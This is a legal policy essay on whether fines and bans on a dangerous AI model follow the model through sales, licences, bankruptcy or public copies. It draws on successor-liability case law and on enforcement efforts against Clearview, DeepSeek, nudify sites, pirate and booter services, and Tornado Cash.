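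In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order requiring All American, which had bought a bottling business, to reinstate Baker, a worker the seller had illegally fired. All American had bought the business knowing that the firing had not been remedied, and had continued to run it without substantial change. The Court thought the order was fair because a buyer who knows about such an order can pay less for the business or make the seller promise to cover the cost.

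The Board had no direct proof that All American knew about the case before the sale. Golden State's president and its manager, who stayed on under the new owner, both testified that they had not mentioned it until the sale was complete. The official hearing the evidence did not believe them. Documents suggested that they had tried to hide the sale from the Board, and All American never called its own negotiators as witnesses. An AI regulator could similarly infer that Firm B knew about an order if Firm B had hired the executive who handled the dispute.

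After the sale, Golden State no longer had to reinstate Baker, since it no longer ran the business, but it and All American were both liable for his lost pay. The same split of duties would not work for M, because Firm A could keep a copy. An order would have to bind both Firm A and the buyer.

The U.S. Supreme Court's later decision in *Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987) shows how much a business can change and still count as a successor. Sterlingwale, a textile company, laid off its production workers in February 1982 and closed that summer. One of its former officers and the head of a major customer set up Fall River Dyeing, which began operating in the old plant in September. The new company hired through newspaper advertisements, bought some inventory at a liquidator's auction and dropped the line of work that had provided 60–70% of Sterlingwale's business.

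The Court still found "substantial continuity". The employees did the same jobs on the same machines under mostly the same supervisors, and over half the work came from Sterlingwale's old customers. The Court did not treat the seven-month gap or the way the company had acquired the assets as decisive.

Whether Fall River had to negotiate with the old union also depended on whether former Sterlingwale employees were a majority of its own workforce:

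Mid-January 1983: 36 ÷ 55 ≈ 65%

Mid-April 1983: 52 ÷ 107 ≈ 49%

The Court accepted the January count because Fall River had a representative group of workers by then, so the company had to negotiate. A rule that used April would have excused it. If a law on AI models copied the majority test, Firm B could avoid it by hiring mostly new engineers. The broader test of substantial continuity would be harder to avoid because it also considers equipment, products and customers.

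Even a successor does not inherit every obligation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that a new employer may have to negotiate with the existing union but is not bound by the old employer's contract with it. Voluntary safety commitments, such as those Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back, might be similarly hard to transfer. A buyer of the weights alone would probably not be bound by them unless it had accepted them or a statute imposed them.

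### The retreat in pollution cases

Several federal appeals courts began to use a similar continuity test in pollution cases during the 1990s. The Superfund law of 1980 requires companies responsible for hazardous waste to pay for its cleanup, and these judges did not want a polluter's business to avoid paying by changing owners.

The courts lost confidence in the test after *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The case concerned parent companies and subsidiaries, not buyers and sellers, but the Supreme Court refused to assume that Congress meant the Superfund law to replace ordinary company law when the statute didn't say so.

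A federal appeals court in New York applied this reasoning to buyers in 2003, in *State of New York v. National Services Industries, Inc*. Serv-All, a uniform rental company, had sold its assets and dissolved, and the business had eventually become part of National Service Industries. A trial judge had ordered the new owner to pay about $12.5 million towards cleaning up a landfill. The appeals court threw out the judgment because it rested on the continuity test. Judge Leval agreed that courts could not use the test without authority from the statute. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge found no de facto merger either, because the two businesses had no continuity of ownership, according to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries.

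In 2005, however, a different appeals court held that General Battery was the successor to Price Battery, whose business it had taken over. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the majority relied on de facto merger as a matter of federal law. The trial court had found continuity of shareholders as well as of staff, products and premises. The traditional test therefore still works against some polluters, but a buyer can greatly reduce its risk by paying the seller in cash rather than shares.

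An article in Environment Reporter (2003) argued that the retreat was a mistake and undermined Congress's aims in passing the Superfund law. The argument has some merit, because a statute meant to make polluters pay is much weaker if they can sell their businesses first. But the courts' position is also reasonable, because Congress can include successors in a law, as the July text of the FRONTIER Act does. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves them out, and after *Bestfoods* a court would be unlikely to add them.

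### Europe's economic unit

EU competition law imposes fines on an "undertaking", an economic unit that may contain several legally separate companies. Restructuring the unit does not necessarily end its liability. The European Court of Justice has applied this idea in three important cases.

*ETI* (2007) concerned an Italian cigarette cartel. A state body took part in the cartel, then transferred its tobacco business to ETI, a new state-owned company that continued the same conduct. The Court held that Italy's competition authority could fine ETI for the whole infringement if the same public authority had controlled both bodies. Otherwise, companies could avoid fines by reorganising.

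The Court extended the idea from fines to compensation in *Skanska* (2019). Three companies had bought all the shares in members of a Finnish asphalt cartel, dissolved those members and continued their businesses. When the city of Vantaa sued to recover what it had overpaid for roadworks, the Court held that the new owners could be liable even though the cartel members no longer existed.

In *Sumal* (2021), a Spanish company had bought trucks from a subsidiary of Daimler, one of the manufacturers the European Commission had fined for running a truck cartel. The Court held that a victim could sue a subsidiary for its parent's infringement if the two formed one economic unit and the subsidiary's business was connected with the cartel.

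No court has yet decided whether the AI Act follows the same approach. If it does, Firm A's owners could not escape a fine by moving the business into a new company, whatever form the transfer took. Even in competition law, the original company normally remains responsible while it still exists and has no structural link to the buyer. An unconnected company that bought only M's weights would probably not inherit Firm A's fines.

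### Who has to obey an order to stop

A debt can follow a business without restricting what the new owner does with it. For an order that forbids something, the question is whom the order binds. Rule 65(d)(2), in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2010), limits a federal court's injunction to people who have actual notice of it and are:

- parties to the case
- the parties' officers, agents, servants, employees or attorneys
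- others "in active concert or participation" with any of them.

Many orders, including the FTC's, also name the company's "successors and assigns". In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (Jackson, 1945), a clothing manufacturer objected to those words in a labour order. The Supreme Court allowed the Board to keep them but held that they could not extend the order beyond what Rule 65 allows. A successor is bound if the defendant is using it to evade the order, or if it is knowingly helping the defendant to disobey. According to Jackson, this depends on the successor's "relations and behavior". A company that is unsure whether it is bound can ask the court to clarify the order before it risks punishment.

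Suppose a court forbids Firm A to run or transfer an AI model, and Firm B then buys the weights, knowing about the order. Firm B is helping Firm A break the order and could be punished for contempt. If the order forbids only running the model, the sale might not break it, and Firm B could argue that it is acting independently. Firm B's position is stronger still if it bought the model before the order was issued, because it could not have been helping Firm A disobey an order that did not yet exist.

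In *Golden State*, the justices held that a buyer who knowingly takes over the business where the wrong happened can be close enough to the seller for Rule 65 to apply. A regulator could argue that M is as important in an AI case as the bottling business was in Baker's, because the danger comes from M. But the justices relied on a finding that the whole enterprise had continued, and a buyer of one file has not taken over an enterprise. They also required that the buyer first get notice and a hearing on whether it was a successor.

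The Labor Board also did not order All American to cease and desist from future unfair practices, because All American's duties did not arise from its own misconduct. This omission mattered little because federal law already prohibited every employer from dismissing people for union activities. It would matter for M if running M is illegal only because of the order against Firm A, since a buyer not bound by that order could legally run it.

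Rule 65 limits what courts can put in an injunction, but Congress could by statute prohibit anyone with notice of an order against a model from running that model. Firm B would then violate the statute by running the model, and the regulator would not have to show that Firm B was Firm A's successor.

### Selling M through a bankruptcy court

A bankruptcy sale can remove liabilities that would normally follow a business to its new owner. Under certain conditions, section 363(f) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a court approve the sale of a bankrupt company's property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. The usual justification is that buyers will pay more if they won't face old claims, and creditors then share the extra money.

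Courts have interpreted "interests" broadly. When American Airlines bought most of the bankrupt airline TWA in 2001, a federal appeals court held that employees' discrimination claims against TWA, including some brought by a government agency, did not carry over to American. The employees could still claim against what remained of TWA, but they had little prospect of full payment.

The protection depends partly on whether people with claims received notice of the sale. General Motors sold its main business to a new company in July 2009, only 40 days after filing for bankruptcy. In 2014 the new company began recalling cars because of an ignition switch defect that staff at the old company had known about. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale could not cut off certain claims by owners who had not received proper notice of it. The new company had also agreed at the time of the sale to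 carry out federal recall duties for cars the old company had built.

If Firm A went bankrupt, a buyer might therefore get M free of Firm A's fines and of claims by people M had harmed. The buyer would normally still have to obey laws on how it uses the property, so a statutory ban on running M should survive the sale. An order addressed only to Firm A is less likely to survive. The regulator would do well to ask the judge at the sale hearing to exclude M from the sale, or to make the buyer accept the order as a condition. Otherwise, the buyer could later argue that the sale had ended the order.

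### Hiring the staff and licensing the model

An AI company can pass on most of its business without selling any of it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders of the AI start-up Inflection and most of its staff, and took a licence to use its models, reportedly paying about $650 million in all. Google made a similar deal with the chatbot start-up Character.AI in August 2024. It hired the two founders and some of the researchers, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Both start-ups continued to operate.

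Successor liability fits these deals badly. The start-up still exists and still owns its models, and the deal has not given its shareholders shares in the larger company. There may not even be an asset sale. However, a footnote in a 2006 appeal in the National Service Industries case suggests that, in injury cases, courts might treat continuing control over, or benefit from, sold assets as a substitute for shared ownership. Plaintiffs cited it in a later case before the New York courts. Someone suing over M could argue that royalties are such a continuing benefit, though Firm A would have licensed M, not sold it.

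Other areas of law have been more flexible. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger it could review, because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how as well as the licence. It then cleared the deal. In the United States, the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after using Character.AI sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a judge refused to dismiss claims that Google was liable for its own contribution to the product. The case settled before any court decided whether Google was liable.

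An order against M might affect the licence-holder more easily than a claim for damages would. If Firm A kept supplying updates and collecting royalties after a court had forbidden it to offer M, a licence-holder that knew of the order would have trouble claiming to act independently. The case against the licence-holder would be much weaker if it had a complete copy of the weights and needed nothing more from Firm A.

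### Three ways to transfer M

The table applies these tests to three possible transfers. In one, Firm A sells M's weights to an unconnected company for a fair price in cash and carries on with its other work. In another, Firm A's owners create Firm B, move the weights, staff and customers to it for a token payment, and dissolve Firm A. In the third, a large company hires most of Firm A's engineers and licenses M, but Firm A survives.

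| Test | Weights sold to an unconnected buyer | Everything moved to Firm B | Staff hired and M licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to take on liabilities | Only if the contract provides for it | Only if the contract provides for it | Only if the contract provides for it |
| De facto merger | No | Probably, where state law accepts the doctrine | No |
| Mere continuation | No | Yes | Very unlikely |
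| Fraud | No, if made in good faith | Probably, if Firm A left debts behind | Unlikely |
| Product line | No, as Firm A can still pay | Possibly, for injuries caused by a product | No, as Firm A can still pay |
| Continuity of enterprise | No | Probably, for injuries caused by a product | No, as Firm A survives |
| Labour-law continuity | Unlikely | Yes, if Firm B knew of the order | Uncertain |
| EU economic unit | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
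| Rule 65(d)(2), order made before the transfer | Only if the buyer knowingly helps Firm A disobey | Yes, as Firm A's owners know of the order | Probably, if the deal helps Firm A disobey |
| Rule 65(d)(2), order made after the transfer | No, unless the buyer then helps Firm A disobey | Needs a new order if Firm A has already dissolved | Only if the two companies go on working together |

The tests work well when the same owners move the whole business. An American regulator would probably have several ways to make Firm B pay, and could also enforce an earlier order against it. But if the owners complete the move before any order exists, Firm B may inherit Firm A's debts but not a ban, since none had been issued.

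Under nearly every test, an unconnected buyer of the weights does not inherit the sanction, even if M is the only valuable thing Firm A ever owned. Courts ask whether the business continued, and such a buyer may have its own staff, customers and brand. This is reasonable for a debt, because creditors can collect from the money Firm A received, but not for a ban, because the buyer can still run M.

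### Would wider liability stop useful sales?

The main argument against extending these rules is that buyers would avoid businesses with uncertain liabilities, including businesses worth saving. Wright accepted that protecting buyers promotes the "free availability and transferability of capital". Chief Justice Stone, dissenting in *Regal Knitwear*, objected that a vague threat against successors could deter people from lawfully buying an employer's business.

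The Labor Board itself changed its position repeatedly. It decided in 1944 not to hold innocent buyers responsible, began holding them responsible in 1947, stopped in 1954 and started again in 1967.

In *Turner*, the defendants warned that liability would cripple the market for cash sales or lead owners to break up companies and sell the parts. Williams replied that buyers in mergers had always inherited liabilities and that mergers still took place. Buyers could insure themselves, have the seller promise to repay them, hold back part of the price or pay less. Selling a company in parts usually raises less than selling it whole, so owners have a reason to accept a lower price for the whole company.

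This reply is persuasive when the likely claims are modest, but not when they are large. Suppose Firm A is worth $100 million as a working business and $60 million in parts, and that only a buyer of the whole business would inherit its liabilities. There is a 20% chance of claims totalling $150 million:

$100 million − (0.20 × $150 million) = $70 million

A buyer would still pay more for the whole company than its parts would fetch. If the chance of the claims rose to 40%, the result would be different:

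$100 million − (0.40 × $150 million) = $40 million

The owners would now break up the company, and its staff might lose their jobs. A cautious buyer would walk away sooner, especially if nobody could estimate the claims. A new kind of AI system may have no accident records or insurance prices to base an estimate on.

The argument is weaker against a ban that follows the model. A buyer who must stop running M can still take over Firm A's other models, its staff and its customers, so the buyer loses only the value of M. If M provides nearly all of Firm A's value, the ban may well prevent a rescue, but a rescue that kept M running would defeat the purpose of the order. A regulator could reasonably make a ban follow M to any buyer who knows of the ban, while leaving old fines and damages with Firm A unless one of the usual exceptions applies. Buyers would need a quick way to find out whether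 a model was under an order.

### A copy with no seller

If someone downloads M from a public site, there may be no seller, price or transfer of staff or customers. The person who uploaded it may never have worked for Firm A, and Firm A may not know the copy exists. No test for successor liability is then met, because nobody has taken over a business.

An older rule that the Supreme Court cited in *Golden State* comes closer. If someone acquires property that is already the subject of a lawsuit, the judgment binds them even if they did not know about the case. This makes sense for a house because it has one set of owners at a time, and a buyer can only get what the seller had. But someone who downloads M gets a new file while Firm A keeps the old one, and a court might not accept that the copy is the same property. The rule also wouldn't cover copies made before the lawsuit began.

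The Superfund law offers a more useful approach. It can make the current owner of a contaminated site pay for the clean-up, as well as the companies that caused the pollution, even if the owner is not a successor to any of them. Buyers who properly investigated the site beforehand have some protection. A comparable law for AI would impose duties on whoever holds the banned weights, so the regulator would not have to trace a chain of companies. But a regulator who finds a copy of M on a rented server may not know who put it there, whereas contaminated land stays where it is and usually has a registered owner.

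## What can be done when the operator is anonymous or abroad?

A regulator that can't reach the operator of an AI service can act against the companies the operator needs, such as app stores, hosts, payment firms and internet providers. Studies of pirate film sites and attack-for-hire services suggest that such action can reduce their use for weeks or months, especially if the authorities act against many sites at once. It seldom closes a service for good, and it does little when a service's users are in one country and its victims are in another, because a country can normally block access only within its own borders.

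### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of someone and gets other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. The company claims to have collected more than 60 billion images. Privacy regulators in four EU countries have fined it:

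| Country | Fine |
|---|---|
| Greece | €20 million |
| Italy | €20 million |
| France | €20 million, then another €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million |
| Total | €95.7 million |

France imposed a further €5.2 million penalty on Clearview in April 2023. The company had two months to show that it had deleted its data on people in France, and it sent no proof (EDPB, *Facial recognition*, 2023).

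By April 2025 Clearview had paid nothing, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The Greek authorities had trouble even delivering the decision. They sent it through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, but, according to an internal document, "no representative showed up to receive it". Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Italy's regulator was still trying to notify the company three years after fining it, and had asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help.

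Delivery would not have got the fine paid anyway. Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. The US government is also unlikely to help voluntarily, since its immigration enforcement agency is one of Clearview's main customers.

Companies with offices in Europe are slow to pay too. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026). But those fines become payable once a court confirms them, and companies such as Google have Irish offices and bank accounts. Confirmation by a Greek court would not make Clearview's fine any easier to collect.

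Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, argued that the company could not obey the French deletion order because nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person lives in France, and Clearview went on searching everyone's photographs. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not identify its foreign users, so it cut off all users. The main difference seems to be that Anthropic's order came from its own government. Clearview has accepted limits in its own country, where it agreed in a 2022 Illinois settlement to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies throughout the United States.

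Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. The Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025. According to the Commissioner's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges concluded that Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that serving foreign police forces does not place it outside British privacy law.

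The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three questions for the court: whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign states is exempt. The charity Privacy International argues that only states, not private contractors, can claim immunity. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court a deletion order could end its business.

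A final win for the Commissioner in the British courts would help with foreign companies whose customers are also outside Britain, and an AI developer could easily be one. But it would not let the Commissioner seize Clearview's money in New York.

Some Europeans have therefore turned to the people who run the company. The Dutch regulator has investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, published by Biometric Update, reports that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued in 2024 that directors are liable if they knew of the violations and could have stopped them but did not. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Austria treats some privacy violations as crimes, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures that a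 privacy regulator cannot. A manager with a conviction or an arrest warrant would risk prison by travelling to Europe. That threatens an executive with business there, but one who stays in the United States could ignore it unless the American authorities agreed to extradite them.

Pressure on customers has probably been the most effective measure so far. Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations that they could face large penalties for using it. Clearview now says it has no customers in the EU. Regulators may have closed the European market to it, but they have not got the photographs deleted, so American police can still search for the faces of people in Europe.

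### DeepSeek and the app stores

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wanted users in Europe and Korea, which gave regulators there more influence over it. Its chatbot app topped the download charts in January 2025 and immediately raised questions about what happened to users' data in China.

DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January 2025. Italy's privacy regulator had asked the company for information, but the regulator's head, Pasquale Stanzione, told ANSA (2025) that he did not know whether the disappearance "was down to us or not". The next day the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In February DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea after that country's privacy regulator raised concerns, but people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed in late April, after the company changed its privacy terms.

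South Korea thus got some of what it wanted in about ten weeks, but Berlin's regulator got less. In May 2025 it asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. According to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, the regulator decided against a fine because it could not have enforced one in China. Instead, it notified Apple and Google on 27 June that the app was illegal content (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025).

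The app was still available in August. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that Google refused to remove it and that Apple had not answered.

Google could refuse because Berlin had sent a notice, not an order. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone report illegal content to the company that hosts it. A host that ignores a good notice risks becoming liable for the content, but only if a careful company could see that it was illegal "without a detailed legal examination". Child abuse images easily meet that test, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a Chinese company's data transfers comply with European privacy law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices turn app stores into judges of complicated disputes, and that an app might be illegal in one EU country and legal in another.

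Apple would also struggle to verify a notice claiming that an app runs the banned model M. It could not tell by looking at the app, and it might not have the weights to compare. A regulator would do better to prove that the app runs M first, then send Apple a binding order.

None of these measures affected DeepSeek's weights, which anyone could download. Microsoft and Amazon both began offering its R1 model from their own servers in January 2025. Blocking only the app was still sensible, because the privacy regulators were concerned about data transfers, and a German who uses R1 on an American company's server, or on a laptop, sends nothing to DeepSeek.

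Blocking access within one country would be a poor defense against a dangerous model. If the model helps people attack computer networks, Germany could block everyone in Germany from using it and still suffer attacks from people using it elsewhere.

### Nudify apps

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Traynor, Redmiles and Kohno (2024) examined 20 popular sites and found that most explicitly targeted women. These services are useful for studying enforcement because their operators often hide their identities, the harm is obvious and authorities have tried many ways to stop them.

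The technology is also easy to replace. An operator can download an image model, put a website in front of it and start charging. When the site closes, the operator loses customers, a web address and perhaps a payment account, but still has the model.

San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most visited nudify sites in August 2024. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The defendants included companies in the United States, Britain and Estonia, and up to 50 people whom the city could not yet name. In June 2025 Chiu announced that one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business, and that ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. Any that only blocked Californians may still be serving users elsewhere.

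Another defendant, the British company Itai Tech, was still running a nudify site more than a year after the lawsuit began. In November 2025 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, fined it £50,000 for not checking users' ages. By then the company had blocked British visitors.

Meta sued in Hong Kong in June 2025 to stop Joy Timeline, the company behind the CrushAI app, from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta, Joy Timeline had repeatedly evaded its advertising checks. It had used at least 170 business accounts, so closing one barely affected the rest. Trucking regulators have a similar problem with chameleon carriers, which re-register under new names to evade enforcement, but advertisers can move faster because opening a new account takes only minutes.

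The lawsuit did not solve the wider problem. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that Meta ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudifying tools after 10 September 2025, bringing the number Indicator had found that year to over 25,000. Meta knows who pays for the advertisements it runs and can reject them, so it could probably do more here than any court in Hong Kong.

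According to the same investigation, Clothoff, one of the best-known of these services, had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October 2025, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Ten leading sites together had more than 10 million visits that month, 4% more than six months earlier. Lawsuits, new laws and removals had therefore not reduced the sites' total traffic, although it might have grown faster without these measures. The count excludes mobile apps and bots on the messaging service Telegram.

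Many of the sites depend on well-known companies. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 of them by hand and inspected their source code:

- Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 sites (73%).
- Google's sign-in service worked on 53 (62%).
- Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through a go-between called Luxury Fintech.

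Withdrawing those services would inconvenience most of the market at once. It might not close many sites for long, since smaller hosts exist and an operator can write a login page in an afternoon. Card payments are harder to replace, because many casual customers will not buy cryptocurrency for a single picture.

Customers also arrive through search engines. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, studied 31 sites that together drew 21 million visits a month and found that simple Google and Bing searches led to them, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*.

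The EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It is too early to measure the ban's effect. An anonymous operator outside the EU has little more reason to fear a fine than Clearview had to fear the Greek one, so the ban may work mainly by making it clear to everybody else that these apps are illegal. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, Apple could hardly claim that it needed a detailed legal examination to recognise that an app advertised as a way to undress classmates is illegal.

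### Ways to bind the companies in between

A notice, such as a removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is the cheapest tool because the sender doesn't have to go to court. But each notice normally covers particular material, so someone has to find and report the next copy.

Blocking injunctions can cover copies that don't exist yet. British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites since 2011, and the orders usually let the copyright owner add new addresses when a site moves. In 2017 the High Court went further and let the Premier League identify servers carrying illegal football broadcasts and have the main internet providers block them during matches. The list of blocked servers changed from week to week without a new judgment. The host of a blocked server received a notice and could ask the court to lift the block.

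An order against M could work similarly. A court would decide once that M was unlawful and define the evidence needed to identify it. The regulator could then add any site that met the definition. This would avoid the problem the American telephone regulator had with One Owl, when it had to open a new case for each new name. Identifying M on a site that serves it under another name would still take some testing, so updates would be slower than for football, where an investigator only has to watch the screen.

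Users can get around blocks by internet providers with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Someone determined to use M would have a VPN within minutes.

Removing an app from the app store is harder to get round on an iPhone than on a computer, because most iPhone users install apps only from Apple's store. Removal does not affect a website, and apps already on the phone keep working unless the operator switches off its servers.

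Most of these services are run for money, so refusing to process their payments weakens the reason to run them. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, fake luxury goods and software in their study. The sellers had thousands of web addresses but few banks willing to deal with them. Pressure over payments also helped persuade Civitai to ban models of real people. It would not affect a free copy of M on a public site, because there would be no payment to refuse.

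Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 combines several of these tools. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers and search engines stop supporting a service that breaks the Act. If that is not enough, the court can order internet providers and app stores to block it. Neither step depends on the operator cooperating or being identified. A law on banned models could copy this arrangement almost directly.

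### How long the effects last

The best evidence on such measures comes from film piracy and "booters", websites that charge a small fee to knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic.

In June 2011 police shut down kino.to, Germany's most popular pirate streaming site, and arrested people involved in running it. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2015) tracked the web browsing of about 5,000 German internet users. Those who had used kino.to reduced their piracy by about 30% in the following four weeks, while their use of legal film sites rose by only 2.5%. Several competing sites then replaced the single dominant one, which made the next shutdown harder.

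Blocking one site in Britain did no better. After internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, many users went to other pirate sites or got round the block. Blocking 53 sites in November 2014 worked better. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016), in *Website Blocking Revisited*, compared heavy and light users of those sites. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, use of unblocked pirate sites did not rise, and total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%. Visits to paid services such as Netflix rose by 6%. The researchers measured only the months just after the block, and their research centre has received funding from the film industry. Still, the contrast with The Pirate Bay makes sense, because a replacement is harder to find when the obvious alternatives are blocked too.

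Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of attack records to test what police action had achieved. They modelled the usual weekly number of attacks, allowing for trends and seasons, and looked for drops after each intervention. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. The effect was bigger when a popular hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, which reduced attacks worldwide for 13 weeks. After the FBI seized 15 booter sites in December 2018 and prosecutors charged several people, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

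A later paper, *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025), examined two waves of booter site seizures that began in December 2022. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned under new addresses, typically within one day. All of those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The returning sites had lost 80–90% of their visitors, however. The first wave reduced some kinds of attack for about six weeks, and the second had little visible effect on attacks.

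| Action | Measured effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Kino.to shut down, 2011 | Users' piracy down about 30% | About four weeks, then a quick recovery |
| The Pirate Bay blocked, 2012 | Little or no fall in total piracy | No lasting effect |
| 53 pirate sites blocked, 2014 | Affected users' piracy down 22% | Through the months measured |
| Booter advertising closed, 2016 | Fewer attacks worldwide | 13 weeks |
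| 15 booters seized and operators charged, 2018 | Attacks down by about a third | At least ten weeks |
| Booters seized in 2022 | Some kinds of attack down | About six weeks |

These effects are small over a whole year. If piracy had returned to normal four weeks after the kino.to shutdown, and attacks ten weeks after the FBI operation, the reductions for the year would have been:

Kino.to: 0.30 × 4 ÷ 52 ≈ 2.3%

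FBI operation: 0.33 × 10 ÷ 52 ≈ 6.3%

The police could repeat the operation every ten weeks, but the weak second wave suggests that repeats may achieve less as operators learn to prepare for them.

Removing many services at once, or closing the place where customers found them, seems to have helped most. A block that stays in force also has an advantage over a seizure if the order lets the authorities add new addresses to the list, because the operator then can't get around it by buying another address. Arrests may have helped in 2018, though the study can't separate their effect from that of the seizures.

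Warning users can also work. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search advertisements telling people who searched for booters that using one was a crime. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. A similar warning about M might deter students and small businesses, but probably not a criminal gang.

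Closing several sites at once might have a longer effect on M than on film piracy, because few hosts could serve a model that large, while dozens of pirate sites offer the same film. However, a user who has downloaded M no longer needs any site, whereas a booter's customer has to return for each attack.

### Code that nobody controls

All these measures depend on some company being able to stop the service. Tornado Cash is an example of a service that nobody can stop. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that mixes many people's deposits and lets each person withdraw to a new account, which hides where the money came from. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or delete the main programs, so anyone can use them for as long as Ethereum runs.

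The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, alleging that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The law that the Treasury relied on lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that owning something involves being able to keep others from using it. Nobody could do that with Tornado Cash's programs, which North Korea could go on using even under the sanctions. The court acknowledged the danger but left it to Congress to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

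If the Treasury named M itself in a sanctions order after its weights had become public, M's users could argue that, like Tornado Cash, a file anyone may copy cannot be owned. They might also argue that published weights are "informational materials", the argument Legion LegalTech made about Anthropic's models.

The argument would be weaker for a particular copy of M. Tornado Cash runs on thousands of computers that jointly maintain one network, and no single operator can remove it. A copy of M runs on a machine that someone owns or rents, and that person can switch it off and refuse access to others. A government could therefore direct its order at people who run M without addressing the file's legal status. It could also prosecute the developers for their own conduct. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed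 money-transmitting business, though his conviction did not stop the programs.

### Blocking too much

Orders against intermediaries often affect people who have done nothing wrong. Many websites share the same internet address, particularly those that use a delivery network such as Cloudflare. A regulator that blocked that address to stop one nudify site could take thousands of unrelated sites offline. In October 2024, Italy's automated system against football piracy blocked part of Google Drive for several hours. Internet providers had 30 minutes to act, which left little time to notice the mistake.

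The risk is greater for a site that hosts models. Hugging Face has more than two million, so blocking the whole site to stop people downloading M would be far out of proportion. An order to remove M's files would be much narrower. Blocking would be easier to defend for a site that exists mainly to distribute banned models and ignores every request to remove them.

Intermediaries may also remove more than the law requires, because they can be penalized for leaving something up but usually not for taking it down. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, GitHub removed the project's source code and suspended its developers' accounts. A month later, the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored much of it. A researcher studying M's weaknesses could lose access in the same way, without a judge having considered the case.

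Payment firms are a particular worry because they don't have to publish reasons or offer an appeal, and a small business that loses its card processing may close before it can complain. Cutting off service without these protections is acceptable for services as plainly harmful as nudify apps. But when the regulator and the developer disagree about how dangerous a model is, a court should decide before a payment firm does.

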